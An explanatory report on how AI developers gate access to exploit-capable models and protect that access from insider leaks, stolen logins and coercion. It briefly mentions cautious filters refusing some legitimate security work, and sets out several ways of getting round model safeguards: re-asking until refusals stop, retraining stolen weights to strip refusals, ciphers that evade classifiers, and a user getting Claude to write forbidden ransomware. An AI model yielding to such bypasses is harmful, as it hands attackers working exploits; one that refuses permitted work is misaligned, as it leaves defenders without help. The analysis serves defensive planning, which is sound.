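# Protecting verified-defender access to dangerous AI from insider leaks, credential theft and coercion

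## What gated access is and what robust would mean

Gated access means offering an AI model, or a less restricted version of one, only to people and organisations that its developer has approved. In 2026 it became the usual way to release the models that are best at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI, two American AI developers, run the two main programmes. Both are meant for verified defenders, who are people and organisations that do protective work, such as finding software flaws so that someone can fix them. Gated access fails if anyone else uses the model. A verified user may leak access, a thief may take over an account or copy the model itself, and someone who can grant access may do so under threat.

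### Why a flaw-finder helps both sides

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended, such as crash a machine or read another person's data. An exploit is a working method, usually code, for taking advantage of that mistake. A defender has to find a vulnerability before fixing it, and often has to build an exploit to learn whether the flaw is dangerous and whether the repair holds. An attacker does the same work up to this point, but then breaks in instead of writing a patch. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user might word this request the same way whether they planned to repair the software or attack it.

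Security tools have always had this double use, but they needed a skilled person to work them. AI models have removed much of that need. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Seven months later, OpenAI had GPT-6 Cyber. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026) reports that researchers used it to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of most servers. The Linux exploits could give an ordinary user full control of a machine.

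Developers normally limit misuse with safeguards such as refusals, filters and monitoring. But attackers and defenders can make identical requests, so safeguards strict enough to stop attackers also stop defenders. In June 2026, Anthropic conceded in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of such a model. A week later it released one anyway, Claude Fable 5, with filters so cautious that they would turn away some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Gated access is the other half of that compromise, in which the developer checks who is making a request because it can't tell enough from the request itself.

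### The two programmes

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing and Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the public. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, received the model for defensive work, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By June, these roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Axios reported that organisations had lobbied for a place during the two months before this expansion. But in June, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend all access to the successor model, Mythos 5.

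OpenAI started earlier than Anthropic and planned broader access. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. In April it announced plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers." Anthropic had a list of a few dozen at the time.

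OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates access levels with a request for an exploit of a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. GPT-5.5 declined the request from an ordinary user but wrote the exploit for a user with trusted access, though it would not try it on a live site. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, built the tool for attacking the live target and tested it on a local copy.

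The two programmes have since become similar. In August OpenAI reorganised its levels into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. In October Anthropic opened three tiers under its Cyber Verification Program and began moving Glasswing members into the highest. The table describes both programmes as of late November and early December 2026, based on OpenAI's help pages and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Penetration testing means breaking into a system with its owner's permission.

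| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Models with relaxed cyber safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development | The same |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users, after a review with the US government | Testing power grids, flight systems, transfers between banks | The same |
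| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | Those, newer general models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |

Anthropic's tiers all include the same models but differ in how much the safeguards allow, whereas OpenAI also reserves its specialised models for the upper tier. Google has a comparable scheme, the Fairwind Program, which, according to Shao, gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

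Biology has a similar arrangement. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*, reports that Mythos 5.2 is the same model as the public Fable 5.2 with looser limits on biology and cybersecurity, and that trusted researchers reach it through two limited-access programmes. TrustList's software directory entry, *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), calls the biology programme the Life Sciences Verification Program.

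### The path of one request

Suppose an engineer at a firm that makes hospital software wants to know whether a flaw in the login page would let a stranger in. Her firm is approved to use a restricted AI model, so she logs in and asks it. An attacker who can bribe, deceive or threaten her doesn't need to break into anything. She will pass every later check because she is the right person on the right machine, doing more or less her usual work. She has then become an insider, meaning someone with legitimate access who misuses it, leaks it or is exploited by others.

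Her login creates a session token, a piece of data that keeps her logged in. If a program sends the request instead, it uses the model's API, the interface through which software reaches the model, and presents an API key, a secret string that identifies the account. A thief who copies the token or the key can pose as her from another continent unless another check prevents it. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list. Anthropic has customers in its two upper tiers turn off API keys, and both companies are tightening their login rules. Unauthorised people used Mythos Preview in April 2026, the month it launched.

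Attackers can also target the firm's own systems. Approval usually goes to an organisation, whose administrator then enables access for particular people or projects. An intruder who takes over the administrator's account can add a user of their own. The firm's machines also store the model's output, which may include a description of an unrepaired flaw and a working exploit for it. Someone who steals that file can use the exploit without access to the model.

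From there the request may pass through a supplier. Anthropic's customers can use Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, or a third-party coding tool. The partners described in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* build OpenAI's cyber models into their own security products. One break-in at a supplier may expose many customers, and the developer may see less of what happens there. For instance, Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support human review of automated safety warnings. Anthropic requires this review by default, so for now the only Bedrock customers it admits are those that already have an exemption from its data-retention rules.

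At the developer's end, the filters apply the rules for her tier and the model answers. The model consists of weights, the numbers produced by training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer. Keyholders are the people or bodies who can grant access, release the weights or switch off the safeguards, and who are answerable for doing so. An attacker who controls a keyholder doesn't need to attack the rest of the chain, because the gate will open in the normal way. Customers can come under pressure too. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over access as one ground for turning it down.

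### Stolen access and stolen weights

Most of the losses along this path are cases of stolen access, which the developer can end by revoking the access it granted. The thief's next request then fails, and the losses stop growing. The thief keeps any exploits he has already made, so it matters how quickly the developer acts.

If someone steals a model's weights, the developer cannot revoke their access. The same is true of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, filtering and banning users all depend on control over access. A stolen copy keeps the model's trained refusals, but whoever holds the weights can often remove those refusals with further training. In AISI's tests, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the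 testers got round this by asking a few more times. A thief who keeps the weights private does less damage than a public release would, but the developer cannot stop him from releasing them and may never learn that he has them.

### Four measures of robustness

No gate is simply robust or not robust. Its quality depends on four things that one can, at least roughly, measure: how likely a compromise is, how long it lasts, how much harm it allows in the meantime, and how much legitimate work the protection blocks. The first three multiply. For *n* users, each with a yearly chance *p* of compromise, an average duration of *d* days and harm *h* per day, the expected yearly harm is about

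$$H \approx n \times p \times d \times h$$

If each of Glasswing's roughly 200 organisations had the 25 users that Specialized Access permits, 5,000 people would have access. If each person had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being compromised in a year, an invented figure that is probably too low, the programme should expect five compromises a year and would have less than a 1% chance of a year with none. Better admission checks and logins can lower this probability, but at this scale they are unlikely to bring the total to zero. There is more room to reduce dwell time, the time between a compromise and its being detected and ended. If the five intruders stay for 60 days on average, they get 300 days of use in total. If the developer cuts each of them off within a day, they get at most five.

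The formula is crude because it assumes that compromises are independent and that harm accrues evenly over time. In practice, a breach at a supplier would compromise many users at once, and an exploit on the first day may do more damage than the next fifty days combined.

Measuring harm also requires a baseline, which is what an intruder could already do with freely available tools. *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists an October 2026 finding on this. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits, for six releases at about $1,000 each. An intruder who used a stolen account for the same job would gain little.

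The fourth measure conflicts with the others, because the easiest way to secure access is to give it to nobody. In August 2026 OpenAI tested how often its models carried out sensitive requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% under Daybreak Red. OpenAI chose these requests because they were sensitive, so the low figures overstate how often an ordinary security team would be blocked. They still show that Blue, the lower tier, barely helps with the hardest work, because it lifts the outer filters but leaves the model's own refusals in place.

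This measure should also include delays and exclusion. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks but says demand is slowing it down. Defenders outside the programme lose more than those who wait. When Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

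### The gate as a head start

A gate loses its purpose once comparable models are available without one. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. Defenders' head start lasts until anyone can freely use a comparable model, even if rivals develop gated ones sooner. Open-weight models are therefore the most important to track.

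In July 2026, AISI measured how far open models trailed closed ones on cyber tasks. On short exercises, GLM-5.2, then the best open model at these tasks, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it did about as well as one released just under seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months behind on its own index. Counted from April, a lag of that length would mean open models matching Mythos Preview's abilities in October or November 2026. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat that spring's unusually large jump.

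Gating is pointless for abilities that open models already have. But a half-year lead over open models can still be useful, given how many flaws Glasswing's partners found in two months. Some observers went further and concluded that gating was already pointless. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a June issue of the security newsletter Risky Business, took that position in its title.

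So each gated model has to be protected for roughly four to twelve months. Its weights must stay safe for that whole period, and a theft in the first week does far more harm than one in the sixth month. The programme can tolerate brief account compromises but not long ones, because an intruder who goes unnoticed for 60 days has had access for a third of a six-month lead. The programme itself must stay secure indefinitely, because each new model behind the gate starts a new period of protection. By Shao's count, GPT-6 Cyber was OpenAI's fourth cybersecurity model of the year.

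The months gained by restricting access protect people only if defenders use them. By June, according to Anthropic, the models were finding flaws faster than defenders could check, disclose and patch them. Any flaw still unpatched when an open model catches up is as useful to an attacker as it was when access was first restricted.

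## Deciding how many people to admit and checking who they are

Admitting more defenders to a gated programme lets them fix more software before freely available models catch up, but it also gives attackers more accounts to steal and more people to bribe. A developer therefore has to decide how many people to admit and how much proof of identity to require before anyone logs in.

### Three approaches to breadth

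Policy researchers use the term differential access for steering powerful cyber tools towards defenders. They divide it into three approaches.

| Approach | When it fits | Who gets the model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Low-risk abilities, especially those that open models already match | Anyone, with subsidies or training for defenders who would otherwise be slow to adopt it | Little oversight of misuse |
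| Manage Access | Medium or higher risk, where many defenders could use the model safely | Vetted users in tiers, with looser safeguards in the higher ones | Slow and complicated administration |
| Deny by Default | Abilities that would give a small criminal group the reach of a state, or find flaws faster than anyone can disclose and fix them | A few closely monitored defenders, or in the extreme only the developer and governments | Most defenders go without |

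To decide how many people to admit, the developer first tests the model on several kinds of cyber work, grades each result on a scale from technical beginner to well-funded state, and uses the highest grade. A model that writes malware only at a beginner's level but finds flaws as well as a state's best team therefore counts as dangerous.

The developer then considers how well each applicant could use and guard the model, and how many other people a successful attack on that applicant would harm. A company that makes an operating system ranks high on both and should be among the first admitted, even though foreign intelligence services already have strong reasons to attack it. A small water utility matters a great deal to its town but may have no staff who could run the model or protect the login. Under Deny by Default, the practical way to help the utility is to admit the firm that writes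 its software.

### A short list or thousands of people

Anthropic began Project Glasswing close to the Deny by Default end. It chose members by how much damage an attack on their code could do, and the organisations it added in June had to meet its security requirements before they got access. Many of them were vendors whose code other organisations and governments rely on, so that one member's patch would protect many outsiders. Anthropic did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release, so it relied mainly on its choice of users.

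OpenAI argued for broad access in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), writing that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." It proposed objective criteria, such as identity checks, which it could increasingly automate. It also argued that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model, so broad access to general models could coexist with tighter controls on riskier abilities. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported that by September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using the company's programme. But OpenAI was more cautious with its most permissive models. It initially offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, the first of them, to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

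A short list also gives the company that writes it a great deal of power. Axios described selective access as a new centre of power in cybersecurity, where access to models has become a competitive advantage. Security firms left off the list have to compete with rivals that are on it, and excluded governments have to wait while others prepare. Objective criteria make these decisions more predictable, but the company still writes the criteria. OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, is not open to every region, and OpenAI does not tell individuals which check they failed.

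The two companies now differ less, because both admit many people to a lower tier and few to an upper one. Anthropic's lowest tier has no default limit on users per organisation.

### How the risk grows with the number of users

Let *p* be the chance that a given user is compromised within a year, whether by theft, bribery or deception. The chance that this user gets through the year safely is 1 − *p*. If the risks are independent, the chance that all *n* users do is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so

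$$P(\text{at least one compromise}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Take the invented figure of one in a thousand again. With 5,000 users, at least one compromise within the year is 99.3% likely. With 50 users the figure is 4.9%. To keep it under 10% with 5,000 users, the developer would need

$$p < 1-0.9^{1/5000} \approx 0.000021$$

or about 1 in 47,000 for each person. That is 47 times better than the starting assumption. Checks at admission can't plausibly achieve this alone, because many compromises start later, when a thief steals a login or somebody bribes an honest user.

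When *p* is small, the chance of at least one compromise depends almost entirely on *n* × *p*. Halving the list therefore helps as much as halving each person's risk, and it is much easier to do and to prove. This is the best argument for a short list, but it assumes that *p* stays the same as the list shrinks. In practice, attackers who want the model would concentrate on the fewer people who have it, and a list of the most important software makers would consist of companies that states already target. If each of the 50 users had a 1-in-50 chance of being compromised, the chance of at least one compromise would be 64%.

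The formula also assumes that the risks are independent, although colleagues share an employer, an administrator and often a supplier. Suppose the 5,000 users work for 200 organisations with 25 users each, and the only danger is a break-in that exposes everyone at an organisation. If each organisation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a break-in during the year, the chance of at least one falls to 18%. The expected number of compromised users is still five, but users are now compromised 25 at a time. If all 5,000 used the same supplier, a single break-in there could expose the whole programme. Correlation therefore makes a year without any compromise more likely, but makes the bad years much worse. A developer should limit both the total number of users and the number who depend on the same supplier.

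Seat limits reduce the chance that someone in the group is compromised. Anthropic counts every administrator towards the limits on its two upper tiers. In its developer console, an organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. If each person has the invented one-in-a-thousand risk of being compromised in a year, a full Red Team Access group of 75 has a 7.2% chance of at least one compromise that year, and a full Specialized Access group of 25 has a 2.5% chance.

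### Helping defenders without admitting them

A short list leaves most defenders without the model. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of them to need such tools. If the number were 200,000, Glasswing's membership of about 200 would cover one in a thousand.

Developers can narrow this gap by giving customers the model's results instead of direct access to it. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the riskiest behaviour occurs when someone can steer the model directly. The company therefore built Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a scanning product. A customer selects a body of code, and the model returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. The customer can't ask the model to turn a flaw into an exploit. Anthropic also approves managed services, in which a security firm's staff run the model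 and give the customer only finished work they have reviewed.

OpenAI takes a similar approach through more than 35 products and services run by its partners. It has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support. Defenders such as water systems, community banks and local governments get priority because many lack the staff to use a powerful model even if they are admitted.

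These arrangements protect many more people, while only the suppliers' staff gain the ability to prompt the model. The supplier still has to check that the code belongs to the customer who submitted it, because a list of unrepaired flaws is valuable to an attacker. A list of fixes also isn't enough for penetration testers, who often have to write exploits.

### Identity documents

Anthropic asks individuals for a physical passport, driving licence or other government photo ID, refuses photocopies, and may ask for a live selfie. OpenAI compares the portrait on a government document with a selfie, and rejects scans, screenshots, and expired or altered documents.

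Passing the identity check shows that someone who resembled the photograph once presented a document that looked genuine. A thief can pass with a stolen document if they look enough like its owner or feed the camera a good enough synthetic likeness. A simpler method is to pay someone to enrol with their own passport and then hand over the account. Better forgery detection would not help in that case, because the passport is authentic.

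Fraudsters can also enrol on a large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. In June 2026 Anthropic made a larger allegation against operators it described as affiliated with Alibaba. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts and 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is roughly 1,150 exchanges per account, or about 26 a day, and an account used at that rate would not stand out from a keen ordinary user's.

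These cases show how many attempts a defender check might have to stop. They aren't evidence that document checks fail, because neither allegation involves accounts that had passed a defender check. If the same operators made 25,000 applications to a gated programme and it stopped 99% of them, 250 would still get in. Distillation takes thousands of accounts because it requires millions of answers, but an attacker who wants one exploit may need only one account.

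Document checks also turn away honest people. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, an applicant complained of being refused despite passing the identity check. A reply said the programme did not allow retries or appeals at the time. OpenAI has since allowed some people to try again, but its support staff still can't override a decision. Anthropic lets applicants reapply after seven days.

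The checking system can be a shared point of failure. On 19 August 2026, a user reported in another forum thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, that several verified people seemed to have lost access at about the same time. OpenAI has since acknowledged and corrected an error in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to apply again. The reported losses are probably connected to this error. Like a breach at a supplier, such an error breaks the independence assumption, because one fault can affect every account that went through the same check.

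### When a name is not enough

A check only helps with the questions the developer thought to ask at the time. The US export-control directive of June 2026 required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company restricted access more widely because it could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, according to GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

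Checking users' nationality was difficult. A network address shows roughly where a connection comes from, but not the user's citizenship. A driving licence, which Anthropic now accepts as proof of identity, usually doesn't show it either. A passport establishes one nationality without ruling out a second. Where Anthropic had approved an organisation, the employer might know its staff's nationalities while Anthropic knew only that the employer was genuine. To apply a nationality rule without shutting out everyone, a developer would have to collect each person's nationality at enrolment, keep it up to date and attach it to every login.

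### Proof of employer

Most users of the upper tiers get access through an organisation. Anthropic asks for the organisation's legal name, address and business registration number, and asks that an administrator apply using the organisation's email domain. A customer who uses Claude through a cloud provider must also run a command that proves administrative control of the cloud account. OpenAI requires an administrator to approve and submit an enterprise's application.

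For Red Team Access, Anthropic also asks for professional evidence. An in-house team needs proof of a working security programme, such as a recognised security certificate, and evidence of its members' skills. A penetration testing firm can offer an industry accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE catalogue, the public register of known software flaws. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two certified testers and a redacted report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm in a public register and usually rejects LinkedIn profiles and screenshots.

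Together these documents make it likely that the organisation exists and does security work. But an attacker could set up a company and wait a year, or buy one that is old enough. The CVE credit may also be losing its value as evidence. By April, OpenAI's Codex Security tool had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes for critical and high-severity flaws. As tools like this spread, a front company could use an ordinary model to find a real flaw, then report it and earn a credit.

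A larger gap is in how an organisation's staff are checked. Once Anthropic has approved an organisation, its administrator can add people without a new application. In the two upper tiers, these people must belong to the team named in the application, and the organisation must sign a statement that it carries out background checks. The strength of those checks therefore depends on the employer's own hiring process.

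An applicant can exploit this by using a stolen identity to get a remote job, passing a video interview and receiving a company laptop and email address. North Korean IT workers have got jobs at American companies this way, with helpers who kept the laptops at American addresses. If such a worker joined an approved security team, the proof of employment would be genuine. The employer could make this harder by meeting new staff in person before giving them access, and the developer could ask whether it does.

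### Authority over the systems tested

Even a genuine tester at a genuine firm can attack a system without its owner's permission. In May 2026 OpenAI wrote that wider access would require more confidence about who is using a model, what they are targeting and whether they have authorisation. Authorisation is the hardest of these to establish, because a request that names a website reveals the target but not whether the owner agreed to the test.

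Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have permission to test the kind of system they name. This evidence is useful, but the applicant supplies it before most of the tests take place. The check would fail if the applicant forged a letter of permission, or had a real letter for one system and then attacked another.

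Developers could check directly whether a user controls some targets. Companies that issue security certificates for websites often ask applicants to prove they control a site by publishing a code on it. A gated programme could require the same before the model touched a live system. This would stop an outsider looking for a way in, though not an intruder who had already taken over the site. The method doesn't work for source code, because anyone can copy a program's code into a private folder and call it their own. Nor would it stop an attacker who builds a replica of the target and develops the exploit there.

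Contracts fill part of this gap. If someone uses a customer's approved credentials in a way that breaks OpenAI's terms for approved organisations, the customer must cover any resulting claims by third parties, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply. Government bodies are exempt if the law prohibits them from accepting such a clause. This gives an established company a strong reason to control its testers, but a front company with no assets has almost nothing to lose.

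### Limits on approved uses

After approving an account, the developer can restrict its use. OpenAI ties Daybreak to a named organisation, workspace or project and leaves it switched off by default. It bans customers from reselling access, relaying requests for others or building Daybreak into a product for outsiders. Anthropic approves internal work first and requires a separate application for each service that a firm sells. It prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working) and the mass destruction of data in every tier.

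Such limits define what counts as a breach and give the developer grounds to remove someone, though they prove nothing about the user. Limits enforced by software also restrict what an intruder can do, which makes them much stronger than rules that exist only in the terms of use. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, a practitioner's blog post, describes joining Anthropic's programme on the condition that ransomware remained off limits, and then getting Claude to write ransomware.

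A verified researcher could help others get around these limits without any hacking by lending a login to a friend, selling an hour's use of it or typing in requests for someone else. The first two might show up as a new device or location, but the third would not, because the researcher is the one using the account. Requiring a new selfie at unpredictable times would catch some lending, but it would also interrupt users more often and give the developer more biometric data to protect.

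### Matching credentials to kinds of answer

Both programmes attach permissions mainly to a user's tier. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes also attaching them to the content of each answer. The developer defines risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publishes the credentials that each one requires. A classifier decides whether each answer falls into one of these categories, and if it does, the system checks whether the user has the right credential. Everyday answers need no credential, and the system blocks clearly harmful requests whatever credentials the user has.

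Wybitul suggests starting with two levels. Most content would need no verification. For advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity, users would have to prove they belong to an institution, with an organisational email address and confirmation from an authorised representative. Outside companies that already verify identities would do the checking. If the classifier rated an answer as high-risk with high confidence, an unverified user would get a refusal naming the missing credential. In borderline cases the model would answer, but the system would keep more detailed logs for later review.

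The proposal addresses a weakness of content-only filters, which have to guess the user's purpose from the user's own words. It also makes it harder to split a harmful question into harmless-looking parts. Someone without credentials might disguise the purpose of each part, but the answers would still contain advanced virology. Parts that fall below the category's threshold would still get through.

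The classifier is the difficult part because a separate one has to run quickly and use little compute, which usually makes it less capable than the model it monitors. An attacker may use a code or cipher that the model can decode but the classifier can't. Wybitul proposes using a technique called gradient routing instead. During training, only examples from a risky field would update a small module within the model, and a gate would be trained to open that module whenever an answer required that knowledge. When the gate opened, an outside mechanism would check the user's credentials and stop the answer if they were missing. Because this detector is part of the model, its abilities should keep pace with the model's. The proposal remains theoretical. Gradient routing had shown promise only in smaller models, and the developer would have to choose the risk categories before training.

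Existing programmes already do this coarsely. Approval under Anthropic's cyber programme leaves the biology safeguards in place, so a thief who takes over a penetration tester's account gains no extra help with biological viruses. Finer categories within cybersecurity could reduce the harm further. An engineer who reviews hospital software has little need for exploits against power-grid controllers, so her account need not produce them. But categories can't separate attack from defence when both need the same exploit. A credential for exploit development would cover a penetration tester and a criminal equally, so the AI developer would still have to ask who owns the target.

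### What a verified name can and can't do

Verification makes fraudulent accounts harder to create and bans harder to evade. A banned user can create a new email address in a minute but can't easily get a new passport, so a developer that recognises returning applicants can keep them out. People who know their real name is attached to every request also have more to fear from misusing the model.

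A developer can measure how well its programme checks applicants by hiring testers to apply with forged documents, front companies and borrowed identities, and counting how many get through. It should also count the genuine defenders it refuses, since a programme could stop all fraud by rejecting everyone. Speed matters too, but it can conflict with careful checking. In October Anthropic aimed to answer applications within seven business days. It has since set a target of two days for Defense Access, which leaves little time to call an employer or follow up a reference.

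None of these checks can establish what a person will do. Anthropic tries to judge this indirectly, by considering who an organisation's customers are and whether someone might divert the model's abilities to another purpose. It is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. But these judgements concern organisations, so they are little help in predicting what any one employee will do. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society, called for personnel vetting adapted to sensitive AI capabilities, but did not rank it among its ten most important priorities.

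Even thorough vetting covers only a person's past. The engineer at the hospital software firm may have a valid passport, a real job, a clean record and written permission for every test, and still sell an exploit if someone later offers her money.

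## Protecting verified accounts from credential theft

An engineer who would never sell her access can still have it stolen. A login has several stages, and a thief can attack whichever is weakest.

### Where thieves take a login

The simplest way to get a password is phishing, which means using a fake message or page to trick someone into revealing a secret. In September 2026, the security company Cofense found emails disguised as OpenAI billing notices to collect ChatGPT logins and payment details (Ahmed, 2026, *Fake OpenAI Billing Emails Target ChatGPT Users in Credential Harvesting Phishing Scam*).

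Many services also ask for a one-time code or a tap on the user's phone. This stops a thief who has only the password, but not one who gets the code and passes it on while it still works. CrowdStrike, a security firm, describes a tool called Evilginx that sits between the victim and the real site. The victim types a password and code into what looks like the usual page, and the tool passes both on within seconds. The tool then keeps the session token that the real site sends back. Other criminals do much the same by phone. TechRadar's *Massive identity theft campaign targeting Okta single sign-on* reports that a group called Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters targeted about 100 large companies this way, capturing codes as staff entered them. Researchers had not confirmed any breaches at the time.

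A thief can use account recovery to get around both the password and the login code. If he controls the victim's mailbox or phone number, he can claim to have forgotten the password and receive the reset link. He can also call the help desk, pretend to be the victim and ask for a reset.

After a user logs in, her browser stores the session token and sends it with every request. Infostealer malware copies these tokens in bulk. API keys are often easier to steal, because a program can't read a code off a phone and many developers leave the program's key in a plain text file. Some accidentally publish the key with their code. GBHackers (2025) describes an experiment in which the research group Entro Labs left working Amazon cloud keys on public sites such as GitHub. Strangers began probing them after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes in the fastest case.

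### How a passkey defeats a fake site

A passkey replaces the password with two linked numbers. When the engineer enrols, her device creates a private key, which it keeps, and a public key, which it gives to the site. The device also records the site's name next to the private key. A login then goes as follows:

1. The site sends a random number, called a challenge, that it has never used before.
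2. The browser adds the name of the site it is actually connected to.
3. The device looks for a private key made for that name. If it finds one, it asks her for a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint and then signs the name and the challenge together.
4. The site uses the public key to check the signature, and confirms that the name and the challenge are its own.

The device therefore sends

$$s = \text{Sign}_{\text{private key}}(\text{site name}, \text{challenge})$$

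Suppose a phishing email takes a verified defender to a perfect copy of the login page at a slightly different address. The browser passes that address to her device, which has no key for it, so the login stops. Even if the page fools her, she has no secret to type into it. If the attacker relayed a challenge from the real site and somehow got a signature, it would contain the fake site's address and the real site would reject it. He also couldn't reuse a recorded signature, because each login has a different challenge.

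All this assumes that the site no longer accepts passwords. If it still does, an attacker can use the fake page to tell her that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for her password instead, so switching off the old login methods matters as much as adding passkeys.

### Synced and hardware-backed keys

The private key also needs to be stored safely. Apple, Google and several password managers offer synced passkeys, which they copy in encrypted form to all of a user's devices through a cloud account. A user who loses her phone then isn't locked out. But a thief who takes over the cloud account and gets through its recovery process may be able to load the passkey onto his own device.

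The chip in a hardware security key creates the private key and signs with it. The chip has no command for exporting it, so malware can request a signature but can't copy the private key. A remote thief would have to steal the device, and its owner would probably notice. But some security keys are small enough to stay plugged into a laptop permanently, so whoever steals the laptop also gets the security key, though not the PIN. Malware can also wait until the owner expects to touch the security key, then submit its own login request.

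### OpenAI's login rules

OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), published on 30 April, announced an optional security setting for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. From 1 June, OpenAI made the setting a condition of access to its most capable and permissive cyber models for individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber. The setting disables passwords and account recovery by email or text message, shortens sessions, and alerts the user to each login.

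OpenAI's support staff cannot reset an account that uses Advanced Account Security, so an attacker cannot get in by tricking them into a reset. According to OpenAI's help page *Advanced Account Security*, users must register two sign-in methods and save a set of single-use recovery keys. After someone enters a valid recovery key, the account stays locked for 48 hours, which gives the real owner time to react to a stolen key if she finds out about the attempt. A user who loses all her sign-in methods and recovery keys may lose the account permanently. This seems a reasonable trade-off for gated access, since a genuine defender can go through verification again.

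On 1 September OpenAI tightened the rule to require a hardware-backed passkey. Members who don't comply can still use ChatGPT, but only with standard model access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* says the rule covers all individual members who want the frontier cyber models. Yubico makes security keys and sells OpenAI's users a discounted pair, so its praise for the rule deserves some caution. However, members can use any key that meets the FIDO standard.

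Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* notes that organisations have to ship hardware keys and replace lost ones, that users with limited dexterity or vision may struggle with them, and that they may be unavailable in some countries. The analysts would prefer software passkeys locked to one device. That would be sensible for most products, but the cost of two small keys per person is hard to object to when the model can write working exploits.

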